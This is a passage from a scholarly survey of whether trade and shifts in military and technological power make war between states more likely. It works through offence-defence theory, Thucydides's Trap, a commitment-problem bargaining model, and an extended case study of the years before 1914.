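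Some studies of the whole international system are more encouraging. In *The Kantian Peace*, an earlier article, Oneal and Russett found that disputes were less likely for all pairs of states when interdependence was high across the world. Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with a model of trade and alliances. Without trade, no network of alliances in their model is both peaceful and stable. Trade gives states a reason to keep more allies and not to attack them. Jackson and Nei point out that trade and alliances both became denser after 1950, while wars between states became rarer. But nuclear weapons spread over the same years, so that pattern cannot show that trade kept the peace.

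## Whether new weapons and shifts in power make war more likely

Trade changes what states would lose by fighting, while technology can also change what they would gain, because new weapons can make territory easier to seize and new industries can change which state is strongest. Political scientists usually study these two effects separately. Those who study weapons focus on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the weapons of the time. Those who study shifts in power examine whether wars start when a rising state catches up with a leading one.

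### When conquest is easy

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. He thought that which is easier depends mainly on technology and geography. A sea between two states, for example, makes invasion harder.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten reasons easy conquest should lead to war. Aggressors expect to win with little loss, and even peaceful states want more land as a buffer because their own borders are hard to defend. Governments also keep more secrets, so rivals misjudge each other's strength, and they sign fewer agreements because even a small violation could be dangerous. Van Evera thinks the belief that conquest is easy has the same effects even when it is false.

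Easy conquest also makes changes in military strength more alarming. Suppose a state now has twice its rival's forces but will soon have only half as many as its rival. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither state can conquer the other at either point. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the state can conquer its rival today, but its rival will soon be able to conquer it. That gives the state a reason to start a preventive war, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

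A new weapon can help one state without making attack easier in general. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, gives the example of tanks. In the 1930s Germany learned to use them before its rivals did, which made it more powerful. During the Cold War, when both sides in Europe had large tank forces, analysts generally thought the defender had the advantage. Technology can also raise the risk of war without favoring attack or defense. Better battlefield medicine, for instance, makes war less deadly for both attackers and defenders.

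### Tests of the theory

Three studies test offense-defense theory. Fearon compares two long periods of European history. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer*, looks at attacks and conquests among great powers and nuclear states. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, model the number of wars and militarised disputes in the whole international system.

| Study | Period or cases | How it judges the balance | Result |
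|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Great-power wars, 1648–1789 and 1815–1913 | By how long and how decisive the wars were | Fewer wars when offence was stronger |
| Adams | Great powers and nuclear states, 1800–1997 | By technology, with deterrence as a third possibility | Technology helps to predict attack and conquest |
| Gortzak and colleagues | Wars and militarised disputes worldwide | At the level of the whole system | Doubtful that the balance matters much |

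Fearon judges the balance between offence and defence by how long and how decisive wars were, because some weapons in a period may help attackers while others help defenders, with no clear way to add up their effects. He takes long, indecisive wars as a sign that defence is stronger, and short, decisive ones as a sign that offence is. From 1648 to 1789, great powers fought each other 20 times, and the median war lasted six years. Much of the fighting consisted of sieges, since an invader who bypassed a fortress left his supply lines exposed. From 1815 to 1913 there were only four such wars, and the median lasted about five months.

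War was therefore rarer when offence was stronger, the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera predict. If the yearly rate of war had been the same in both periods, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about one time in 100. But the two periods differed in many other ways. After 1815 a diplomatic settlement among the great powers resolved many of the disputes behind earlier wars, and great-power war had already been growing rarer since the sixteenth century. Fearon's comparison is good evidence that other causes of war can outweigh the offence-defence balance, but it only weakly supports the claim that stronger offence brings peace.

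Fearon also reports two facts that support the theory. First, 59 of the 67 interstate wars after 1815 in Small and Singer's data were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. This fits the theory because distance makes attack harder, but neighbours also have more to quarrel about. Second, great powers have been at peace with each other since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which make it almost impossible to conquer a state that has them.

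Adams's result may depend partly on the half-century in her data when nuclear weapons discouraged attack. Those years could produce a link between technology and war even if conventional weapons had made little difference. Her focus on the strongest states also helps explain why her conclusions differ from those of Gortzak and colleagues, since a count of all wars and disputes includes many between small states with old weapons. It is also hard to assign the whole world a single balance between attack and defence, because the same technology can favour attack on an open plain and defence across a sea.

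Van Evera's own case studies, of Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, support the theory. But he includes diplomacy in the balance between offence and defence, so an alliance that protects a weak state counts as stronger defence. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. He argues that in an earlier version of the European case, nearly all the support for the theory came from British and German diplomacy and very little from weapons.

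### Why easy conquest might make leaders cautious

Fearon argues that the nineteenth century was peaceful because stronger offence makes the result of a war more extreme. A ruler who lost a war in 1750 might give up a border town, while a ruler defeated after Napoleon could find an enemy army in the capital.

He illustrates this with a state that values territory at the square root of its share, so each extra province is worth less to it than the one before. If war gives it either all the territory or none, with equal chances, the expected value is 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the territory for certain. If total victory, total defeat and an even split are equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as holding about 32 per cent for certain. The possibility of stalemate makes war more attractive, so the state will demand more in return for peace. If its rival has the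 same preferences, they can agree on any division that gives each at least a quarter in the first case, but each needs at least about 32 per cent in the second. The range of possible settlements is therefore wider when the outcomes of war are more extreme.

Defeat became more dangerous for rulers. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, according to Fearon, no great power's monarch lost the throne because of a war. He cites a study covering 1815 to 1975, which found that 18.8 per cent of regimes that fought a war were violently removed during it or within three years of its end. The figure was 29.5 per cent for regimes that lost and 44 per cent for those that lost a war they had started. States that started wars also won more often after 1800, as would be expected if leaders had begun to wait for better odds.

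Van Evera accepts that easy conquest could make leaders cautious, but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who gave this as their reason. Leaders may have become more careful after 1815 for domestic reasons, such as fear of revolution, whatever they thought about weapons.

Stronger offence may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As offence grows stronger, their welfare first falls and then rises again. Welfare here reflects spending on arms as well as losses from fighting, so the risk of war need not follow the same curve.

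### Why a declining state might attack

A shift in power can prevent a settlement that both states would prefer to war, because the rising state may not honour today's terms once it is stronger. The same commitment problem can undermine a promise to keep trading.

Suppose A is declining, B is rising, and they have to divide something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region. Revenue of 1 next year is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor, so all the revenue from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20 if δ is 0.95.

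1. If A fights now, it wins everything with probability p₁, but war destroys a share d of all future value. A can expect p₁(1 − d)/(1 − δ).
2. If A keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the full 1.
3. By next year, A's chance of winning will have fallen to p₂. B could then fight and expect (1 − p₂)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), so it will not accept less, whatever it promised earlier.
4. A's best possible peace is the total value minus what B will insist on, which is [1 − δ(1 − p₂)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

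A will fight if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 4. This simplifies to:

(p₁ − δp₂)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(1 − d)

For example, let δ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.6 and d = 0.1. War now is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 = 10.8 to A. If A's chance of winning will drop to 0.4 next year, B will then insist on 10.8, which is worth about 10.3 today. That leaves A at most 9.7 of the total of 20, so it attacks. If A's chance will only drop to 0.5, the best peace is worth about 11.5 to A, and a settlement is possible.

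| Share of value that war destroys | A's chance of winning must fall from 0.6 to below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.13 |
| 50% | No fall is large enough |

With these values of p₁ and δ, no shift in power can make war unavoidable if war would destroy more than about 35 per cent of future value. A nuclear war would easily destroy more than that.

Slower shifts must be larger to make A prefer war. If A's chance of winning falls steadily over n years, δⁿ replaces δ in the condition. When war destroys 10 per cent of future value, A's chance must fall below 0.46 in one year, 0.34 in five years or 0.15 in ten. If the shift takes 14 years or more, even a fall to zero is not enough, because A can take most of the revenue in the meantime. More patient leaders would fight over slower shifts. With δ = 0.99, a fall to 0.31 over thirty years would be enough.

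The model assumes that both states know each side's odds of winning and the cost of war, that the winner keeps everything for good, and that no other state interferes. It also assumes that the two states can divide the revenue in any proportion and that nothing can stop B from growing. If B could give up the source of its future strength, for example by accepting limits on its army that A could check, the problem might disappear. In practice, leaders disagree about the odds, which could cause a war even when the condition does not hold.

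### Weapons that a rival might be building

Power often shifts because a state decides to build weapons, and a rival can threaten to attack if it does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that this threat should work if the rival can see the weapons programme clearly, because the weaker state will not start one that is certain to bring an attack. War is more likely when the programme is hard to observe. The weaker state may then try to build the weapon in secret, and its rival may attack to stop a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

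Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe had modelled the spread of a new weapon two years earlier. In their model, a state that already has the weapon is more likely to attack a rival when the rival's acquiring it would greatly shift the balance of power. Their examples include the spread of muskets in New Zealand and the end of the American nuclear monopoly. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, so even a very large expected shift in power does not always lead to war.

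### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known historical count of power shifts comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. He calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian's account of Sparta's fear of Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve (75 per cent) ended in war. The 95 per cent interval, calculated by the method used earlier for booms, is 51 to 90 per cent.

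That figure cannot show whether power shifts raise the risk of war, because the list has no comparison group of similar rivals whose relative power was stable. Some cases also cover so much time that war was likely anyway. The Habsburg-Ottoman rivalry, for example, counts as one case, with wars from 1526 to 1699.

The sample of cases may also be biased. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project tried to include every case since 1500, but it found its cases in works of history, and there is no agreed measure of national power. Historians write a great deal about rivalries that ended in war, so they may have overlooked peaceful shifts in power or described them in other terms.

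The 16 cases are not independent either. Three of the 12 wars come from the two world wars, because Germany's and Japan's parts in the Second World War count separately. Twelve of the 14 cases before 1945 ended in war, while the two since then, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, ended without one.

DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, discuss a book by Steve Chan that criticises Allison's project. In his review, Levy agrees with Chan that many great-power wars occurred without a power transition and that some transitions were peaceful, but he adds that transitions could still have a strong effect on the probability of war. Levy also thinks Allison is wrong to treat the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was largely over by 1912, and German leaders were more worried about Russia. In that case, the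 war would still involve a power shift, but between different states.

Allison's list also mixes struggles for a region with struggles for world leadership. Sweden challenged the Habsburgs in northern Europe, while the Dutch and the English competed for trade around the world. Levy suspects that the two kinds of rivalry carry different risks of war. If so, the 75 per cent average may not describe either well.

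### Whether war is more likely between equals

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, is older than Allison's project and has led to more statistical work. According to the theory, war is most likely when a rising state reaches rough equality with the leading one and is dissatisfied with the existing order. Researchers usually define equality as at least 80 per cent of the leading state's power.

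In the same roundtable, Patrick Rhamey says studies consistently find that war is more likely between states of roughly equal power. Because transitions between the very strongest states are rare, much of this research includes weaker states. As with the studies of trade, a result for many pairs of states may not hold for great powers.

The research also conflicts with the commitment problem, under which a declining state should attack before its rival overtakes it. Rhamey cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke which found that the rising state more often attacks after it has moved ahead. Other researchers in the same tradition have found that the risk is highest before the overtaking. Levy says that the timing remains unsettled and that scholars have paid too little attention to who starts these wars. Equal power may therefore raise the risk for some other reason, such as each side thinking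 that it could win.

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow finds no support for power transition theory in his data on wars since 1648. He concludes that rising and leading powers fight for standing much more often than for security or material gain. But he has to judge each state's main motive, and a state that fights for standing may do so because its power is changing.

### Why Britain and the United States did not fight

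Britain and the United States are the most important peaceful case on Allison's list. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s and that of the whole British Empire by 1916. In late 1895 a dispute over Venezuela's border caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and a few weeks later the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that war with America had become more than a possibility.

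Salisbury also considered preventive war, though only in hindsight. In a letter quoted by the Belfer Center, he regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the power of the United States. By 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought Britain would certainly lose a war with the United States and should not waste time preparing for one. Britain gave way in disputes over Canada, Latin America and the future Panama Canal.

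The commitment model offers one explanation for why Britain did not fight the United States. By the time Britain was alarmed, its chance of winning was already low, so it had little to lose from a further fall. If that chance was 0.2 and war would destroy 10 per cent of future value, the chance would have to fall below about 0.04 within a year to make war unavoidable. Britain also faced more dangerous rivals closer to home, above all Germany, and could find no allies against the United States in the western hemisphere.

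Power transition theorists argue instead that the peace held because the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had built and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. This is plausible, but Levy points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure satisfaction. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to call a rising state satisfied just because it did not fight.

### How fast technology shifts power

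In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that which country invents a new technology matters less than which one adopts it most widely. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread slowly because firms have to reorganise their work and train people to use them. Rasler and Thompson, by contrast, focus on which country dominates new industries early on.

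In Ding's account of the American rise, Germany led in several new science-based industries, such as chemicals, in the late nineteenth century. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. It gained the larger productivity advantage, but only over several decades.

Shifts that slow would rarely satisfy the condition for war in the commitment model. By the Belfer Center's figures, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 19.9 to 13.6 per cent between 1860 and 1913, while Germany's rose from 4.8 to 14.8 per cent. As a rough guide, suppose that Britain's chance of winning a war between them equalled its share of their combined manufacturing. That chance would have fallen from 81 to 48 per cent, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95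 and war destroying 10 per cent of future value, it would have had to fall about 13 points in a single year, or to 49 per cent within ten years, to meet the condition. Even with δ = 0.99, Britain would only just have reached the threshold after half a century.

Military power can shift much faster, because a state can turn existing industry into weapons. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, France and Britain together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1937 Germany spent twice as much as they did. If their chance of winning had followed their share of the spending, it would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.33 in four years. In the model, a shift this fast makes war unavoidable if war destroys 10 per cent of future value, for which the threshold is about 0.45, but not if it destroys 30 per cent.

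Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions and concerns economic power. A technology that takes forty years to raise productivity could still produce a decisive weapon early on. Leaders may also react to what they expect a technology to do, and they may wrongly expect a rapid shift in power.

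## The years before 1914

Critics of the idea that trade prevents war cite the First World War more often than any other case. McDonald (2012) notes in *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal International Relations Theory?* that a century of research has produced hundreds of explanations for the decisions of July 1914. Several give trade or technology a central role.

### Trade and investment among the future enemies

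World trade nearly doubled between 1896 and 1913, growing by about 4 per cent a year. *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* (Mulligan and Levy, 2019) reports that foreign investment rose from 7 per cent of world output in 1870 to 20 per cent in 1913. One reason was the gold standard, under which governments fixed the value of their currencies in gold. Britain, France and Germany used it by 1873, and Russia joined in 1895. Most large economies raised tariffs from the late 1870s, which slowed the growth of trade but did not reverse it.

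Much of this trade was between states that would soon fight each other. The table gives 1913 figures from Gartzke and Lupu's *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (2011).

| Future enemies | Share of the first state's trade | Share of the second state's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Britain | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Germany and France | 7.0% | 11.7% |
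| Austria-Hungary and Britain | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Austria-Hungary and France | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Britain, France and Russia together accounted for 32 per cent of Germany's trade but only 11 per cent of Austria-Hungary's. Total trade equalled about 38 per cent of output in Germany and 16 per cent in Austria-Hungary, so trade with these three future enemies was worth about 12 per cent of German output and less than 2 per cent of Austro-Hungarian output. German trade with Russia alone equalled about 5 per cent of German output, four times the level that counted as heavy trade in Oneal and Russett's study. The data have no 1913 figure for Serbia, so the table leaves out trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, the first two states to go to war.

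Firms also had large interests in rival countries. Six German factories in Russia made 80 per cent of the country's chemicals, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, and Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on Silesian coal.

### Railways, guns and battleships

The world had about 125,000 miles of railway in 1870 and more than 620,000 by 1913. Railways allowed a continental power to move more than a million men to its border in about two weeks. Beyond the last station, armies still moved on foot and by horse. The telegraph let governments exchange messages within hours, so they could set short deadlines. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, and Germany gave Russia 12.

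In 1897 the French army adopted a 75-millimetre field gun with a mechanism that absorbed the recoil. Older guns jumped backwards with each shot, so the crew had to aim again. The new gun stayed in place and could fire about 15 rounds a minute, and other armies soon bought similar guns. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose ten heavy guns and turbine engines made it superior to every existing battleship. Because this included Britain's own battleships, Germany had a chance to compete in the new class of ship almost from the start.

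Quick-firing guns and machine guns helped defenders more than attackers, as trench warfare in 1914–18 later showed, yet most general staffs planned to attack. These weapons did not make conquest easy, but Van Evera's theory requires only that leaders believed it was easy.

Industrial strength was shifting too. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain. Russia was much poorer, but its industry grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1890s and 6 per cent a year from 1907 to 1913. Russia's population of about 170 million was two and a half times Germany's.

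### Forty-three years of peace in Europe

No European great power fought another between 1871 and 1914. Some fought weaker states, as Russia did against the Ottoman Empire in 1877–78. Russia also lost a war to Japan in 1904–05, which is a great-power war on some lists.

The peace survived several serious disputes. In 1893 France demanded territory from Siam, a British client, and Britain advised Siam to give it up. In 1898 French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile until France withdrew. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese vessels. Britain did not retaliate, although it was Japan's ally. Germany challenged French control of Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911, and backed down both times.

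These outcomes fit poorly with an older theory of the war. The historian Adam Tooze describes the view, common among Marxists and many liberals, that the war was a clash of expanding states driven by commercial and industrial interests. If that view were right, the war would probably have started over colonies, and Britain would have fought France or Russia in the 1880s or 1890s. Historians cited by Gartzke and Lupu also find that business leaders mostly opposed war.

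The Moroccan crisis of 1911 gives the clearest evidence that financial ties restrained a government. As the dispute dragged on, French and Russian investors withdrew money from Germany, the Berlin stock exchange fell, and German financiers pressed for a settlement. Germany softened its position soon afterwards, though it had other reasons to do so, including a navy too weak to face Britain and France together. Germany also responded to the financial pressure in part by enlarging its army, which set off an arms race on land.

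Military planners knew that war would be expensive. In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on strategy, concluded that financial pressure might defeat Germany, but only in a long war that would also damage Britain's economy.

### From mobilisation plans to the July crisis

The argument that railways and shifting power led to war has several steps:

1. France and Russia were allies from 1894, so Germany had to plan for a war on two fronts.
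2. Russia needed longer to mobilise because of its size and thin railway network. The German general staff planned to use the delay to defeat France in about six weeks and then move its armies east by rail. This was the Schlieffen Plan.
3. France wanted Russia to be able to attack sooner. In 1912 and 1913 the French government tied its loans to the construction of military railways in Russian Poland.
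4. In 1914 Russia also approved a large expansion of its army, due for completion in 1917. Germany would then have too little time to defeat France first.
5. Some German leaders concluded that if war was coming, it had better come soon. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged a preventive war on these grounds in the spring of 1914.

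Foreign lending therefore helped create the shift in power that Germany feared, even as it gave investors a reason to want peace.

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A week later Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, and Serbia accepted most of the demands. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July to support Serbia. Because Germany's war plan depended on speed, it declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. German armies invaded Belgium on 4 August to get around the French border fortresses, and Britain declared war that night.

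Railway timetables constrained German leaders less than this sequence suggests. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay neutral and asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. But the general in charge of the railways later argued that he could have moved most of the armies east, and the general staff had kept a separate plan for an eastern war until 1913. German leaders had few options in August largely because their generals had stopped preparing any other plan.

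There is better evidence that fear of Russia mattered, but fear alone may not have been enough. Suppose Germany had a 60 per cent chance of winning in 1914 and war would destroy a tenth of all future value. In the bargaining model of a declining state, war would be unavoidable only if Germany's chance were going to fall below 40 per cent by 1917. If war would destroy 30 per cent, the chance would have to fall to about 3 per cent. Fear of Russia would therefore have made war unavoidable only if German leaders were very pessimistic about 1917 or optimistic about how much war would destroy.

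Mulligan and Levy doubt that most leaders expected a short war. They point out that Moltke changed the Schlieffen Plan to leave the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could keep trading through it. That trade would have mattered little in a six-week war.

Scholars still disagree about what German leaders wanted. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that Germany was bluffing. Jagow thought that the more firmly Germany supported Austria-Hungary, the quieter Russia would stay, and Russian leaders likewise expected their own firmness to make Germany back down. The political scientist Keir Lieber, whom they cite, argues from newer evidence that German leaders seized a chance to start a war they wanted. If Lieber is right, trade failed to deter Germany even though about a third of its trade was with the countries it was about to fight.

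### Whether economic ties were too weak in the east

Gartzke and Lupu argue that trade kept the peace between states that traded enough with each other. The disputes over Siam, Fashoda and Morocco involved states with close economic ties, and none led to war. In south-eastern Europe, where states traded much less with each other, wars broke out in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. The First World War also began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

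Gartzke and Lupu argue that the war spread because alliances passed decisions to the states with the least to lose. Russia had backed down in the Balkan crisis of 1909, and both Russia and Germany did so in 1912–13. Each then worried that its ally would stop trusting it and made firmer promises. Trade made the problem worse in one respect, because each side knew that war would be ruinous for the other and expected it to give way. Gartzke and Lupu compare this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The drivers crash if each is sure that the other will swerve.

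The Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden traded heavily and remained neutral, while most of the European states that joined the war later, such as Bulgaria, Romania and Greece, had weaker economic ties.

The argument rightly includes the crises that ended peacefully, which most accounts of 1914 leave out. But the east differed from the west in more than trade. The western disputes were mostly about distant colonies, while the Balkan wars were about territory that the Ottoman Empire was losing and several new states claimed. States might well have fought over that land however much they traded with each other.

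Two pairs of great powers also fit the theory badly. Austria-Hungary and Russia each did only about 4 per cent of their trade with the other, yet they avoided war for 43 years despite repeated crises in the Balkans. Germany and Russia traded more than any other pair in the table, and they were the first great powers to go to war with each other in 1914. Gartzke and Lupu can explain the second case by alliances, but that would mean alliances, more than weak trade, account for the general war.

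Mulligan and Levy add that eastern Europe was less isolated than the theory suggests, because the Balkan states borrowed heavily from western banks. Austria-Hungary and Serbia also traded little partly because of their quarrel. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock, in what became known as the Pig War, and Serbia found other customers.

### Trade expectations and tariffs

Copeland argues that states become aggressive when they expect to lose trade. In Germany's case, he argues, expectations about trade worsened from the 1890s, which led the country to seek power overseas and brought it into conflict with Britain.

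Mulligan and Levy object that the change Copeland describes happened roughly two decades before the war, and that German expectations were less uniform than he suggests. In 1913 and 1914, many German business and political leaders thought that continued peace and trade would strengthen their country's position in Europe. Mulligan and Levy also find that leaders were unwilling to fight a European war over commercial disputes. Copeland's theory may help explain the naval rivalry with Britain but does little to explain why Germany supported an attack on Serbia.

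Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney think that trade barriers matter more for peace than the volume of trade. In a sample of 32 states from 1865 to 1914, they found that states with lower barriers took part in fewer militarised disputes. They argue that tariffs protect firms that cannot compete abroad and have little to lose from war, while free trade strengthens exporters, who have more to lose. Before 1914 trade grew mainly because transport became cheaper, even as many governments raised tariffs. If McDonald and Sweeney are right, trade in this period was heavy but not free, so the war is weak evidence against the view that free trade brings peace.

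Tariffs between Germany and Russia rose before the war, as this theory predicts. But Gartzke and Lupu suspect that tariffs and war had the same causes, since a nationalist government is likely to want both protection and a bigger army. Mulligan and Levy cite research by Cornelius Torp that also casts doubt on the political mechanism. Torp found that the well-known pro-tariff alliance of German landowners and heavy industry had limited influence on trade policy or on foreign policy more broadly. McDonald and Sweeney's statistical result also concerns disputes of all sizes, and their sample contains only one general war.

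### Whether prosperity made armies harder to raise

Rowe argues in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* that growing trade weakened every great power's security. He starts from the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, which holds that more trade raises the earnings of whatever a country has in abundance compared with the rest of the world. The European powers all had plenty of labour, so trade pushed up civilian wages, and armies found it harder to attract and keep soldiers. Each government began to fear it was falling behind its rivals, which gave it a reason to fight before its position got worse.

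Rowe finds signs of strain in several countries:

- Britain, which relied on volunteers, needed 34,000 army recruits a year from 1910 to 1913 and got about 28,600.
- In France, nearly 77,000 men evaded their military obligations in the ten years before 1912.
- When Germany's population grew by 5 million between 1888 and 1902, its wartime army grew by 500,000. Similar population growth between 1902 and 1910 added only 175,000.
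- Austria-Hungary had fewer infantry battalions in 1914 than in 1866, despite having almost 20 million more people.

Warships also became more expensive. The British navy estimated in 1891 that rising prices caused about two-thirds of the cost overruns on its latest ships, and design improvements only a third.

Rowe calls this evidence preliminary, and some of it has other explanations. The German army preferred rural recruits because its leaders feared that urban workers would spread socialism. When the government decided in 1912 and 1913 that it needed more men, it enlarged the peacetime army by a quarter in three years, from about 607,000 to 761,000. That would have been difficult if labour had been the main constraint.

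A bigger problem is that a shortage affecting every army need not weaken any of them relative to the others. Germany feared Russia because Russia seemed able to raise ever larger forces. Rowe's theory may explain why governments felt under pressure, but not why that pressure led to war in 1914.

### States that lost the economic contest

Mulligan and Levy argue that economic ties first restrained the great powers and later pushed some of them towards force. Once war between great powers had become too costly, governments competed for influence through loans, trade treaties and military advisers. Britain and France did well because they had the most money to lend. Austria-Hungary, Russia and Italy did badly, and after a series of setbacks from 1911 they turned to their armies instead.

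Italy acted first, invading Libya in September 1911 partly because its companies had failed to gain influence there. The invasion weakened the Ottoman Empire, which encouraged the Balkan states to attack it a year later.

Serbia's victories in the First Balkan War alarmed Austria-Hungary. In October 1912 its foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, proposed a customs union to tie Serbia's economy to the empire's. But Serbia had already found other trading partners during the Pig War, and Austria-Hungary was so short of money that it had to borrow in America at 6.5 per cent. By early December the plan had failed. On 5 December the emperor mobilised 27,000 troops on the southern border, and two days later Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, who had repeatedly demanded preventive wars, returned as chief of the general staff. Berchtold threatened Serbia with force twice in 1913.

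Russia had similar trouble in the Ottoman Empire. When a German general took over a military mission in Constantinople in late 1913, Russia asked France to threaten the Ottomans with a financial boycott. France refused because German banks would have replaced French ones. Russia had too little investment there to apply pressure itself, and it failed to get a seat on the council that managed the Ottoman debt. In February 1914 Russian ministers and commanders discussed how to seize the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the tsar later approved stronger forces in the region.

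This explanation includes effects across the whole system, which the studies of pairs of states would miss because they compare each pair's trade separately. A French loan to Serbia, for example, could reduce Austria-Hungary's influence, and Austria-Hungary's military response could then alarm Russia.

The order of events in Vienna fits the theory well, but there were other causes too. Serbia was winning a war and gaining territory, which would have worried Austria-Hungary even if no one had proposed a customs union. Austria-Hungary's generals had also been asking for military measures throughout November, before the customs plan failed. Mulligan and Levy do not think either government was deliberately preparing for a general war. Their account helps explain why Austria-Hungary and Russia were unwilling to back down in July 1914. It does less to explain the role of Germany, which had gained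 more from trade than either and whose support made the attack on Serbia possible.

### What Angell argued, and what the war did to trade

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that war between great powers had become economically irrational. Modern wealth depended on trade and credit, so a conqueror could not seize it without destroying much of it and harming its own banks and businesses. The illusion in the title was the belief that conquest pays. Angell thought governments could still go to war as long as they held that belief, and he wrote the book to persuade them to give it up. He is often misremembered as claiming that trade had made war impossible.

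The outbreak of war did not prove Angell wrong, although Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that many observers took it as proof that states care more about power and security than about wealth. Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, considers Angell's economic argument well founded. The historian Charles Maier offers a fairer criticism. He thinks Angell overestimated the strength of economic interests and underestimated the force of alliances.

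Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, used new data to show that the states fighting the First World War replaced lost trade by trading with other partners. These partners were second-best, but the cost of adjusting was small compared with the other costs of the war. This seems hard to reconcile with Glick and Taylor's estimate that lost trade cost twice as much as the lives lost. Part of the difference may be that Glick and Taylor included the years after the war, when trade was still recovering.

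Gowa and Hicks conclude that trade deters war less when states can easily reach other markets. Britain and France could buy from the United States, while a British blockade could cut Germany off from much of the world. Trade should therefore have deterred Germany more than its western enemies, yet Germany invaded Belgium knowing that Britain might fight.

### Comparing the present with 1914

Odd Arne Westad, a historian at Yale, is among those who see a close resemblance between today and the years before 1914. James Lindsay summarises an interview with him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published in November 2026. In both periods, Westad says, a long peace and growing trade allowed new powers to rise, while nationalism and populism spread. He worries most about the belief, which took hold in 1914, that an inevitable war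 is better fought now than later.

Westad does not think history has to repeat itself. His main lesson is that governments should end small conflicts before they grow. The Balkan Wars suggest that this may not be enough. The great powers contained those wars in 1912 and 1913, but afterward Austria-Hungary was more willing to use threats, and each alliance was more confident that the other would give way again.

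Mulligan is more cautious about such comparisons. He points out that historians have to explain more than four decades of peace between the European great powers as well as the war that ended it. Rising powers, economic rivalry and competition for territory were present for most of that time. A politician who treats those conditions as a warning of war should also ask why they did not produce one in 1885, 1898 or 1911. The situation in 1914 also differed greatly from today's. None of the powers had nuclear weapons, and Germany faced two allied rivals on its borders, which is why its generals thought a few weeks could decide the war.

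One general war broke out in the 44 years from 1871 to 1914, a rate of 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the 1.9 per cent for general wars since 1495. Because the estimate rests on a single war, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 12 per cent. The 2.3 per cent figure is also probably too high, since scholars chose 1914 as the end of the period only because war broke out that year.

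## The years between the world wars

Trade between the great powers was near its peak when the First World War began in 1914. The Second World War began in 1939, ten years after trade had started to collapse, and by then a growing share of the remaining trade took place within rival blocs.

### The collapse of trade and the rise of blocs

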